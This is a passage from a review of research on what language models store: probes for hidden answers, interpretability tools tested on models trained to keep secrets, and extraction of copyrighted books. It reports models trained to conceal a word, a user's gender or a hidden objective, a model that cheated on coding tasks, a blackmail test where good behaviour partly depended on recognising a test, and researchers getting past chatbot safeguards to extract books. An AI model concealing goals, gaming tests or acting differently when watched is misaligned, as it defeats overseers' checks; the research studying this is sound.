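Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. The model is more likely to write "Volvo" than three of the incorrect answers, and "Volvo Buses" than none of them, so K is 3/8. The probe scores the correct answer higher in all eight pairs. But its highest score is below 0.5, so it identifies the correct answers only by comparison with the others, and a cut-off of 0.5 applied to each answer separately would have rejected all six.

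The probe ranked answers better than any output score did, for every model and every type of question. The average relative gap was 40%. With a gap of that size, if the best output score ranked 50% of the pairs correctly, the probe would rank 70% correctly. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, and the researchers could not explain the difference. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) similarly reports that probes identified the right option more often than the models chose it.

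In the most surprising cases, the probe ranked highest a correct answer that the model practically never gave. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each question. For 56% of the questions, every answer was wrong, so they added the correct one themselves. In 9% of all questions, the probe scored the added answer above every wrong one. The figure fell to 7.2% when they counted only questions where the model also gave the correct answer a probability below 1%.

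These hidden answers limit what a developer can gain by sampling many answers and choosing the best. The models' standard answers were right 21.2% of the time on average. Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%. If the correct answer had always been among the candidates, the probe's choices would have been right 32.0% of the time.

The 9% is open to doubt because the added answer was the only candidate the model hadn't written itself, so the probe might have picked it out for being unfamiliar rather than correct. The probe's training makes this less likely, since the right answers it trained on were ones the model gave readily. Adding wrong answers that the model had also never produced would test this more directly.

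### Hidden, or waiting for a better question

Nobody had trained these models to withhold anything, so their failure to give the answers needs another explanation. Calderon and colleagues suggest that such facts may seem accessible only from the inside, but that the models would state them given the right context. Gekhman worked on both papers, and their accounts are partly compatible. *Inside-Out* defines knowledge as hidden when a score based on the model's internals is higher than the best possible score based on its outputs. But the team could try only three output scores and, because of cost, used one wording of each question. Another wording, or a few lines of background, might have narrowed the gap.

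Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) argue in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* that most supposedly hidden knowledge is already present in the model's output scores. They gave a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, 1,200 logic problems, each with a proposed conclusion. Half the conclusions were valid, but the model answered "YES" to all of them. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96. The model's score for "YES" minus its score for "NO" separated them nearly as well, with an AUC of 0.89. This difference was usually smaller for invalid conclusions, but it never fell below zero, where the model would have switched to "NO". Moving that threshold raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, and putting four worked examples in the prompt did about as well. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the probe's advantage over the output scores almost disappeared.

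A misplaced threshold can't explain the results in *Inside-Out*, however, because K depends only on the order of the scores, which moving a threshold doesn't change. Villuri and colleagues also tested whether a conclusion followed from premises in the prompt, which doesn't require a stored fact. A bigger problem for *Inside-Out* is their finding that, when models wrote free answers, ten features of the visible text predicted whether an answer was right at least as well as a probe on the activations did. A probe that seems to detect stored knowledge may therefore be picking up how right answers tend to look.

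A direct test would be to repeat the questions that Gekhman's models got wrong 1,000 times, this time adding the opening of the relevant Wikipedia article, as Calderon and colleagues did with other models. If the models then answered correctly, they could recall the facts and the original questions were poor prompts. If they still failed, some other context might work. Whether a different prompt can elicit a fact matters most to outsiders testing a closed model, who can only try more prompts.

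### Why thinking helps with simple facts

The effect of thinking is indirect evidence that context matters, because a model that thinks writes some of its own context. Thinking let models trained for it recover 40% to 65% of the facts that Calderon and colleagues had found encoded but not directly recalled, compared with less than 20% of the facts that were not encoded. Recalling these facts takes no chain of deduction, so thinking probably helped mainly by bringing out what the model had stored. It helped most where direct recall was weakest. For example, it cut GPT-5's disadvantage on reverse questions from 9 points to 2.

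Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, investigated how this works, mostly with Gemini 2.5 Flash. They first replaced the model's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. On 1,000 difficult factual questions, the model answered 26.2% correctly with this filler, compared with 20.6% without thinking, even though the filler contained no information. Each extra token gives the network another round of computation before it answers. But beyond about 2,000 tokens, more filler made the results worse, and filler never did as well as real reasoning.

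The rest of the benefit seems to come from related facts that the model mentions while thinking. The researchers collected these facts, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and gave the rest to the same model with thinking switched off. This recovered most of the improvement, measured by how often at least one of up to 100 attempts was correct. A model that has just written down when and where Oasis formed is apparently more likely to produce the name of the club.

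The model may invent the related facts. The team checked them with web searches and found that reasoning containing an invented fact was substantially more likely to end in a wrong answer. Plausible related facts are therefore a weak reason to believe the model's conclusion.

Asking for reasoning doesn't always help either. When Calderon and colleagues told the Gemma 3 models to think step by step, the three larger ones became more likely to give the right answer at least once in eight attempts but less likely to give it consistently. Even models trained to reason may not reason in the way that best helps recall. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that such models recalled facts better when the prompt told them to think step by step, an instruction they don't need for mathematics. Further training on factual questions improved their recall.

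### Beyond Wikipedia

Calderon and colleagues found that the best models encode nearly all the facts they tested, but these were facts that models were unusually likely to have learned. They came from the opening summaries of Wikipedia articles, and the researchers chose ones that they expected models to have encoded. Developers value Wikipedia as training data, and other websites repeat much of its content. Even the obscure facts in the study come from subjects that have a Wikipedia page. The researchers acknowledge that the result may not extend to other sources. The strongest models missed most of the hardest questions in Li's rare-fact quiz, and the Wikipedia study gives no reason to think that they had stored nearly all of those answers.

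Models may also store information about rare subjects. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of the OLMo 2 models for names that occurred exactly once and wrote multiple-choice questions about them. A probe scored 84% on these questions, while the models' own answers scored 54%. The two scores measure different things, so the 30-point difference is not the share of facts that the models store but cannot state. The search also matched exact spellings, so it could have missed other mentions of the same person or place. Still, probes did much worse on events after the models' release, mostly scoring between 50% and 65%, so a single mention may leave information in a model that its answers don't show.

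### Testing one wording and deploying another

A hospital pharmacist might test a model by naming a drug and asking for its side effects. But a doctor using the model may describe a side effect and ask which drug could have caused it. If the model behaves as GPT-5 did on the Wikipedia facts, the test will overstate how dependable it is. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 83% of the facts it had encoded, but all four questions, direct and reverse, for only about 65%. The pharmacist would have to ask questions in both directions to find this difference.

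Rewording a question without reversing it had little effect on overall success rates. Calderon and colleagues compared formal and conversational versions in 104 statistical tests and found no significant difference. But similar overall rates can hide differences in which facts a model gets right. If a model fails on 50 facts in one wording and a different 50 in another, the totals are equal, and a pharmacist who tried only one wording would not find 50 of the failures. The researchers had also removed every ambiguous question, and doctors' questions won't all be so clear.

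The test should also use the same thinking setting as the finished system. Thinking is slow and expensive, so a hospital might test the model with it on and then switch it off to save money. In the strongest models that Calderon and colleagues tested, 10% to 20% of the facts were accessible only with thinking. These checks need not be expensive for a hospital. Running the full set of Wikipedia questions on one of these models cost about $500, and fewer repetitions would cost less.

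Testing a model with only one wording of a question can falsely reassure someone who hopes it has not stored a fact. A chatbot might tell a divorced man nothing when he asks about himself, but still complete a newspaper report about him for someone who pastes in the first half.

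## Testing interpretability tools on models trained to keep a secret

A chatbot that never mentions a man's divorce may still have stored information about it, and a tool that reads the model's activations might find it. But nobody could check the tool's answer, because there is no independent record of what the model has learned. The same problem affects the hidden answers that Gekhman and colleagues' probe seemed to find.

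Researchers can create the missing record by training a model to use a fact without stating it. They then see whether someone with an interpretability tool (a tool for reading a model's internals) can work out the fact. Chemists check a method of analysis in much the same way, by adding a known amount of a substance to a sample. The test is valid only if the model has learned the fact. The answer must also come from the model's internals, not from an easier source such as broad hints in its replies.

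### A secret word

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained 20 copies of Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, to play the party game Taboo. Each copy hinted at its own secret word, such as "smile", but did not write it, even when a player guessed it. The word appeared nowhere in the training conversations or the prompts, so the model had to infer it from descriptions. The model presumably also had to represent the word internally to give sensible hints, and the researchers tried two tools for finding the word there.

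The first was the *logit lens*. A language model keeps a vector for each token of the text, and each layer updates that vector. After the last layer, the model compares the vector with a stored vector for every word in its vocabulary, which gives each word a score, and turns the scores into probabilities for the next word. The logit lens applies this final step early, to a vector h from a middle layer:

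probabilities = softmax(W × norm(h))

W is the table of stored word vectors, and norm rescales h. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. Suppose we skip the rescaling, h is (2, 1), and the vocabulary has only three words: "smile" at (1, 1), "the" at (1, 0) and "porridge" at (−1, 1). Multiplying each word's numbers by the matching numbers in h and adding the results gives scores of 3, 2 and −1, which softmax turns into probabilities of 72%, 27% and 1%. "Smile" is therefore the most likely word at this layer, even if later layers lower its score and the model writes "the".

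The team used layer 32, where the secret word had often stood out. They averaged each word's probability over the whole reply, dropped the words the model had written, and took the top one or five as guesses.

The second tool, a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

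The directions d are the same for every input, while the weights a vary, and training pushes most of the weights to zero for any one input. Each direction, or feature, often corresponds to a recognisable concept, which researchers identify by looking at the texts that activate it most. Cywiński and colleagues used a ready-made SAE with about 16,000 features, picked those with the highest average activation over a reply and translated them into words. In the "smile" model, feature 9936 was strongly active on several tokens of a reply that did not contain the word "smile".

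Each method had ten attempts at each model. These are the percentages of models whose word it found:

| Method | Right at least once in ten attempts | Most frequent guess right |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the word | 0 | 0 |
| Trick questions written by another model | 17.5 | 0 |
| Starting the model's reply for it, before the game | 15 | 0 |
| The same, after three turns of the game | 70 | 60 |
| Another model guessing from the hints | 95 | 80 |
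| Logit lens, top word | 35 | 25 |
| SAE, top feature | 35 | 10 |
| Logit lens, top five words | 75 | 20 |
| SAE, top five features | 55 | 10 |

Both tools clearly did better than asking the model, but another model that read the hints, as a human player would, did best. The researchers give this result little weight because hints would be unlikely to reveal a more complex secret, such as a hidden goal. That is reasonable, but it also means the game could not show that anyone needed the tools. The logit lens's 75% also makes it look better than it is, since it allows up to 50 guesses per model. An auditor who had no answer key and chose the most frequent guess would have been right for at most a quarter of the models. The paper still concludes that such tools can "reliably extract" the word.

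### Three kinds of secret

Later that year, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of secrets in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. The first was again a word. The second was the user's gender, which the model had learned and used to tailor its advice, but denied knowing. The third was an instruction given to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. The model followed the instruction, for example by replying in Polish, without revealing it.

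The researchers first checked that the models had learned their secrets. On questions whose right answer depended on the user's gender, the original model did no better than chance. Without being told the gender, the trained model did about as well as the original did when the prompt stated it, so the trained model was using a fact that it would not state.

A smaller model then played the auditor. Given the type of secret, a conversation and one tool's output, it had one guess at the word or the gender and five at the instruction. On ordinary conversations, output from the logit lens and the SAE improved its guesses in most cases. As a control, the researchers ran the same tools on the original models, which had no secrets. That output helped only with the coded instruction, because the original Llama could already decode some Base64. The control is good evidence that the tools detected something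 added by the secret-keeping training.

The ranking changed when the user asked for the secret outright, and the best methods used no activations. One started the model's reply with words such as "My secret is:" and let the model continue. Another had the model write the user's next message, in which the user guesses the secret. Such methods succeeded more than 90% of the time on the gender and the instruction. Almost every method failed on the word, although also asking for it in another language made a notable difference. Among the tools that read activations, the logit lens did best on the word and the instruction, and the SAE did best on the gender.

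Cywiński and colleagues explain why the tools did worse here. A model can refuse a question without using the secret, so its activations may not contain the secret then. An auditor therefore has to find a prompt that makes the model use the secret before any tool can detect it. If a tool finds nothing, that may only be because the prompt didn't make the model use the secret.

The follow-up also casts doubt on the earlier scores. In its first draft, the word and gender models were trained without any unrelated conversations, which biased their activations towards the secret and made the tools look unrealistically good at finding the word. For the final version, the researchers mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation. The 20 models in the first study were trained only on the game, so their logit lens and SAE scores are probably inflated in the same way.

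According to Cywiński and colleagues, outside auditors who test models before release generally see only inputs and outputs, so they can't use the logit lens or SAEs. The most successful methods work through text, which is somewhat encouraging for these auditors. But writing part of the user's message and letting the model finish it requires more than standard access, so an outsider may need the developer's permission. The auditor in these tests also knew that there was a secret and what kind of secret it was, which someone auditing a commercial model doesn't know.

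### Asking questions of the activations

Lists of words and features leave a lot to the auditor's judgement. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about activations in plain English. An activation oracle starts as a copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens, and at each placeholder the researchers add an activation vector v from the other model to the oracle's own vector h:

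new h = h + |h| × v / |v|

The formula stretches or shrinks v to the length of h, so that activations from different sources have a similar strength. If h has length 10 and v has length 2, v is multiplied by 5. The oracle learned from about a million examples, which included questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and questions about which words came before or after the activations. Training took about 10 hours of graphics-processor time for a model with 8 billion parameters and 90 hours for one with 70 billion.

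The oracle was right about the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that read activations. On the coded instruction, it scored 59%, against 52%. It matched or beat the best text-only method on two of the three secrets. Karvonen and colleagues also gave it the difference between a model's activations before and after further training. From this it could identify, for example, that the training had been about risky financial advice, although the prompt had nothing to do with money.

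Oracles have a weakness that a word list doesn't. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that text alone. Given activations from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, it could recover the tower's name and then answer "Paris" from its own weights. The correct answer wouldn't show whether the model being studied had stored the tower's location.

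Planted facts about invented people avoid this problem. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on 500 biographies and interviews for each of 100 invented people, covering details such as a favourite food. They then gave a model only the words "My name is" and a person's name, and asked the oracle about that person's details. The oracle came from the original model, which had never trained on these people, so recovering the name would not reveal the details. For open-weight models, the oracle answered about 14% of the questions correctly, compared with about 5% for a version without oracle training. For Claude Haiku 3.5, it answered 35% correctly.

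The models themselves got more than 80% right when the researchers asked them directly. The oracle's weaknesses explain only part of the gap. In a similar test, probes managed only 25%, so a prompt containing only a name may not bring much of the biography into the activations. The stored facts were also fragile, since the same models did little better than chance when the researchers asked yes-or-no questions instead. Still, someone with no reason to suspect concealment should begin by asking the model what it has learned. Karvonen and colleagues found that simple prompting also works well for detecting false statements. They also report that the oracle often guesses wrongly without indicating any doubt.

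### The words a model is ready to say

The logit lens assumes that a middle layer represents words in the same way as the last layer, which becomes less true the further back one looks. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a correction called the Jacobian lens. For each layer they measured how a small change in the activations there alters the final layer, both at the same token and at later ones, and averaged this over 1,000 texts:

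J = average of (change in final layer / change in this layer)

probabilities = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

J is a table of numbers that translates one layer's activations into the last layer's terms. If no translation were necessary, the formula would reduce to the logit lens. The averaging picks out words that the model is generally disposed to produce at some point, not only those that come next in one particular text. J has to be calculated only once for each layer, so the lens takes little compute to use.

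Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research for general readers, describes a simple test of whether the model uses what the lens displays. Researchers asked Claude to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed the word "spider", which was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8.

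For a planted secret, Gurnee and colleagues used a model from a blind audit in 2025. Samuel Marks and colleagues had trained it to believe that reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, have certain biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The model catered to these biases and concealed that it was doing so. The audit tested whether teams could discover this objective, with or without access to the model's internals. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind and co-wrote both of the papers on secret words, recalls that the task was difficult and took many researchers a while. His account is in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic invited.

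The Jacobian lens gave a clue to the objective even on unrelated prompts. When the user asked for 17 times 23, for example, "reward" or "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words at the start of the reply. Neither word ever appeared for a comparison model without the objective, and the logit lens showed neither in the model that had it. But the researchers already knew which two words to count. In the published examples, most of the listed words are ones like "chat", "assistant" and "bot", so an auditor would have had to notice the odd ones out. Nanda was still very impressed, because the lens could have suggested an explanation that people had struggled to find.

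A second test used a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. On ordinary coding requests, the lens displayed words such as "fraud", "trick" and "secretly" at the start of the model's replies, but almost no such words for a comparison model. Gurnee and colleagues regard these words as signs of the model's intentions. However, the words were already common after the model had trained on documents describing ways to cheat but before it had practised cheating, so they may partly reflect what it had recently trained on.

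Commercial models usually have no planted secret to check a reading against, so researchers have to change something inside the model and see whether its behaviour changes. In one safety test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 handles a company's email and learns both that an executive plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair. It attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. The lens displayed "fake" and "fictional" early on, which suggested that the model had recognised a staged scenario. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the patterns for about 30 such words, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. If that result holds, part of the model's good behaviour in the test depended on recognising it as a test. Nanda thinks the effect is probably real, but notes that removing the patterns also makes the model less likely to write those words, and a model that doesn't write "this is a test" in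 its reasoning may reason differently from there on.

The lens can also miss information that a model is using. When Anthropic's researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while Claude was reading a Spanish passage, Claude named the language as French but still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the text. It was evidently using information about the language in a form the lens doesn't capture. Gurnee and colleagues warn that the lens might miss a well-practised bad habit in the same way. It might also miss a concept that has no single-word name, because it can display only single tokens.

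### False positives

A tool that finds a planted secret may also find secrets where there are none. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that appeared to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had tested so many small regions that some were bound to seem responsive by chance. With 200 tests and the usual threshold of 5%, about ten will give a positive result even when there is nothing to find. One common correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which for 200 tests gives 0.025%.

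The paper reproduces the mistake with BERT, an older language model, using random weights. Although this network had learned nothing, some components of its activations correlated with whether a film review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance. A correction for multiple tests would remove the correlations, but not effects that are well above chance in a trained network and no larger than in a random one, such as part of the signal in Glocker and colleagues' race probe. The paper also cites work in which SAEs found features that looked meaningful in untrained networks.

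To guard against this, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers state what they are trying to explain, report their uncertainty and run the same analysis on networks that lack the supposed mechanism. These controls include a network with random weights, a network with only some of its weights randomised, and a version saved partway through training. Each control tests something different, and for a planted secret the most informative one is usually the same model without the secret. Cywiński and colleagues used this control, as did Gurnee and colleagues.

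One comparison model can't establish how often a tool gives false alarms, though, and an auditor needs to know that rate. Suppose 10 models in 1,000 have a hidden objective, and a tool flags 90% of those and 10% of the rest. It will flag 9 models correctly and 99 wrongly, so only one flag in 12 will be right. Tests on models with planted secrets mostly measure the 90% detection rate. Nanda expects the Jacobian lens to produce many false positives and would use it to suggest explanations, which other methods would then have to confirm.

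### How far a network can be read

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that many questions about a network's workings have no single answer, even with perfect controls. A network may contain several routes that can each produce the same output on their own. Researchers who find one route have correctly described something the network can do, but another team may find a different route and give an incompatible explanation. The attempts to locate facts in GPT-J had a similar problem, because edits in different places worked about equally well. The paper therefore recommends giving up the search for one true description and judging an explanation by whether it predicts what the network will do and helps people control it.

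Gurnee and colleagues are more optimistic about how much of a model's reasoning people can read. They claim that models keep a small set of representations that they can report and reason with, and that these let people see reasoning the model doesn't write out. Nanda accepts the core of this claim, and his team reproduced some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, though some of the effects were weaker or less clean. He still regards the lens as a rough approximation that might not help in a given investigation, but adds that almost no existing tool can be relied on to help every time.

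Part of this disagreement is about what counts as reading a network. Replacing "spider" with "ant" and getting the right number of legs meets the demand for prediction and control, even if "spider" isn't the only correct description of what was there. But this demonstration covers one fact in one prompt, so it doesn't support the claim an auditor would need to clear a model, that the rest of the network contains nothing of interest.

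Tools that find planted secrets also may not find what a model has picked up in ordinary training. Cywiński and colleagues planted each secret in a single round of extra training, and suggest that a secret that arises more naturally may be spread more widely through the network and so be harder to find. Nanda worries that models with planted behaviour may represent the planted subject all the time, as the word models in the first draft seem to have done. For both reasons, the tests may make the tools look better than they are. The invented people in Karvonen and colleagues' test each appeared in 500 documents, and the oracle still got most of their details wrong. The man whose divorce was in the local paper may have appeared in only one, among trillions of tokens about other things, so if an oracle didn't mention the divorce, that would be very weak evidence that the model hadn't stored it.

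## Copyrighted books and lyrics inside commercial models

A novelist can test whether a model has memorised a passage from her book by giving it the start of the passage and comparing its continuation with the published text. She doesn't need to plant a secret in the model first. If the model reproduces a long enough passage word for word, it has almost certainly memorised it, but it may have memorised the passage even if it doesn't reproduce it.

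### From one passage to a probability

The usual test of extraction takes 100 tokens of a text, gives the model the first 50 (about 37 English words) and checks whether it produces the other 50 exactly. In the simplest version, the model always writes the most probable next token, so one attempt settles the result. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how this version can miss text that a model is able to reproduce. Pythia 12B, an open-weight model, matched the first 36 tokens of a continuation, but the correct 37th token was the second most probable, so the model wrote a different one and never returned to the original. Chatbots usually pick at random among the more likely tokens, and with that setting Pythia would produce the whole continuation 16.2% of the time.

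Hayes and colleagues therefore calculate p, the probability that the model continues word for word:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Each factor is the probability of the correct token given all the text before it. Because there are 50 factors, p is tiny unless they are all close to 1. If each factor is 90%, p is about 0.5%. Anyone who has the weights can calculate p by running the passage through the model once, without generating any text.

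The chance of getting the passage at least once in n independent attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

because 1 − p is the chance that one attempt fails, and (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that they all do. With p = 0.01 and n = 100, P is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. A novelist who tries such a passage 100 times therefore has a 37% chance of never seeing it, and she would need 299 attempts to have a 95% chance of success. The same arithmetic applies to a large number of users. If a million people each give a model the opening of a passage with a p of 0.1%, about 1,000 of them will get the rest.

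### Two hundred books

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) applied this measure to 200 books and 14 models. The books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that circulated through file-sharing and became training data for several models. The researchers picked 100 at random and chose the other 100 by hand, including bestsellers, obscure titles and books by authors who were suing Meta.

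They took a 100-token excerpt from the start of each book, then another starting ten characters later, and so on to the end. *The Great Gatsby* yielded about 27,000 overlapping excerpts. The overlap matters because a model may continue a passage correctly from one starting point and not from another a few words away. The researchers counted the second half of an excerpt as extracted if p was at least 0.1%. They then calculated coverage, the share of the book's characters that fall within at least one extracted half. The table gives coverage, in percent, for two novels at three stricter thresholds. *Sandman Slim* is by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta.

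| Model | Book | p at least 1% | p at least 10% | p at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9 | 75.4 | 43.3 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Llama 1, 65 billion | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5 | 15.0 | 4.4 |
| Llama 1, 65 billion | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Pythia, 12 billion | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
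| Pythia, 12 billion | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

All three models were trained on both books, so a book's presence in the training data is a poor guide to how much of it a model has memorised. Most of the 200 books had coverage below 2% even in Llama 3.1 70B, but that model had memorised *Harry Potter* and George Orwell's *1984* almost entirely. Such cases are not visible in an average, since the model had memorised only about 0.6% of excerpts drawn at random from Books3. Coverage of the same book also differs between models of similar size. For *The Alchemist*, it was 49% in Llama 3.1 70B but 4% and 6% in models from DeepSeek and Alibaba.

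The figures also depend on how much text the model receives. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* rose from about 12.5% with 50-token openings to nearly 80% with 800-token openings. Some passages in other books, however, stayed below the threshold at every length.

The test supplies a piece of the real text each time, so high coverage doesn't mean that anyone can extract the whole book at once. Cooper and colleagues did manage this for *Harry Potter*. Given only "Mr. and Mrs. D", the beginning of the first line, Llama 3.1 70B generated a nearly exact copy of all 304 pages. This is an extreme case, and it relied on control over how the model selects its words, which customers of a closed model usually lack.

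### What came back from commercial products

Developers of commercial chatbots train them to refuse requests for copyrighted text, and some also filter the output. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of four products in August and September 2025. The researchers couldn't calculate p because the companies don't reveal the probabilities. Instead they compared what each product wrote with the book and counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. The only text they supplied from the book was a short piece of its opening.

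In the best run for each product, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, Gemini 2.5 Pro 76.8%, Grok 3 70.3% and GPT-4.1 4.0%. Gemini and Grok returned the text when asked directly, but the researchers had to get past safeguards in Claude and GPT-4.1. Claude also returned nearly all of three other books, two of them out of copyright.

These results can't be used to rank the products by how much they have memorised, because the settings differed and GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its 4.0% may reflect its safeguards more than its weights. The results also aren't typical of books in general. Ahmed and colleagues tried 13 titles, mostly ones that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised heavily, and even so most attempts on the copyrighted books returned 10% or less. They told the companies about the problem in September 2025, and their method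 still worked on some of the systems when they checked again in December.

A product can also stop reproducing a text that its model still encodes. In 2023 the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and submitted 100 articles that GPT-4 had allegedly memorised. Ravichander, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models*, found that by May 2024 GPT-4 no longer reproduced them exactly, probably because of further training or an output filter. They then tried a less direct test, which removes a word that is hard to guess from its context and asks the model to fill it in. When the test flagged an article as memorised, it was right 65% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. This is modest evidence, particularly as the unseen articles used for comparison came from CNN, whose style may make missing words easier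 or harder to guess. The test did better on fiction, where 82% of the passages it flagged came from books presumed to be memorised.

### Whether the model could have written it anyway

A developer might object that a match with a book proves nothing because a language model can produce almost any text, and for some tests this is correct. A chatbot told to repeat a sentence from *Harry Potter* will do so whether or not it has trained on the book. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) reports the same flaw in a published method, which searches for a prompt that makes a model write a chosen sentence. The method got Llama 2 to produce a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after Llama 2's training had ended.

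To distinguish memorisation from predictable text, researchers can run the same test on comparable text that the model cannot have trained on. If the model reproduces the unseen text just as often, the test is not evidence of memorisation. The test is less reliable when the continuations are very short. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues gave OLMo 2, whose training data is public, 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its training cutoff and 5,000 from after it. With ten-token continuations, the model matched 7.5% of the passages it had trained on and an estimated 1.8% of the unseen ones, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation was ordinary predictability. With 50-token continuations, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%.

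Length is also the main complaint in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026). Another team had reported that specially adapted commercial models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. The team counted any five consecutive words that matched, and the outputs it searched totaled about 100 times the length of the book. Its prompts also included detailed summaries of the passages it was looking for. Cooper accepts the matches that ran to hundreds of words as genuine, but does not accept the overall percentage. Cooper co-wrote the study of 200 books, the tests of the four commercial products and the Wikipedia comparison, and so has a stake in the stricter standard. But the criticism is easy to check, and the other team could answer it by running its method on books the models had not seen.

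The 2025 study of 200 books did include such controls. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues also tested four books published in 2025, after Llama 3.1's training. Apart from copyright notices and well-known quotations, no passage came close to the 0.1% threshold. In one of the novels, Emily Henry's *Great Big Beautiful Life*, the most likely of about 62,000 continuations had a probability of roughly 1 in 10 quadrillion.

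The threshold could therefore have missed many memorised passages. To find them, the 2026 study compared each of four books with a later one by the same author. A passage in the earlier book counted as memorised if its probability was higher than that of any passage in the later book, after the researchers had removed quotations from older works. These new thresholds were very low, between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. By this measure, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* and almost none of *Killer Instinct*. A single later book is limited evidence for setting a threshold, but even when the researchers raised it 100,000-fold, 55.6% of *The Da Vinci Code* still exceeded it.

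Hardly anyone could extract most of those passages. If a passage has a probability of 10⁻²¹, a 95% chance of extracting it requires about 3 × 10²¹ attempts. With 100,000 attempts per passage, only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* would be extracted word for word. Another 56% of the book is encoded in the model but can't be extracted in practice.

A subtler form of the objection is that models can complete passages that were removed from their training data. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), researchers deleted every exact copy of 1,000 passages that a small OLMo model had memorised, then trained a new version. The new model could still complete a significant share of them. Cooper and colleagues reply that such experiments leave near-copies in the data, which can teach the model the same words. That is plausible, since much of the deleted text was boilerplate and the test required only 25 tokens.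 Even so, extracting a passage shows only that the model trained on those words somewhere, possibly in a review or on a fan site rather than in the author's book.

### What two courts found in the weights

In November 2025, courts in Munich and London each ruled on whether a model contained copies of its training data. In the Munich case, GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine popular German songs, including Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken". According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), GEMA argued that OpenAI's chatbot reproduced large parts of the lyrics verbatim in response to simple queries. OpenAI argued that its models store no specific texts and only reflect statistical patterns, according to Chambers' *The historic ruling of the Regional Court in Munich*.

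The Munich court ruled largely in GEMA's favour. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* reports that the court was convinced that GPT-4 and GPT-4o "reproducibly contained" the lyrics, and held that this made a copy in the legal sense. The court's reasoning assumed that weights can fix a particular text without storing it as text. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* quotes an account in which memorised content has token probabilities "often close to 100%". At 99% per token, a model would produce a given 50-token stretch of a song in about 61% of attempts, so what OpenAI calls a statistical pattern is also what GEMA calls a copy.

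German law permits copying for text and data mining. According to Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*, the court applied this exception to assembling the training data but not to training the model. The court also held OpenAI responsible for the output, rather than the user who asked for it. According to Härting's *GEMA wins against OpenAI*, the court reasoned that the model's design and training, which came from OpenAI, largely determined its output. This argument is stronger because the queries were simple. Cooper and colleagues think the case against a developer is weaker when a user needs thousands of attempts to get a passage.

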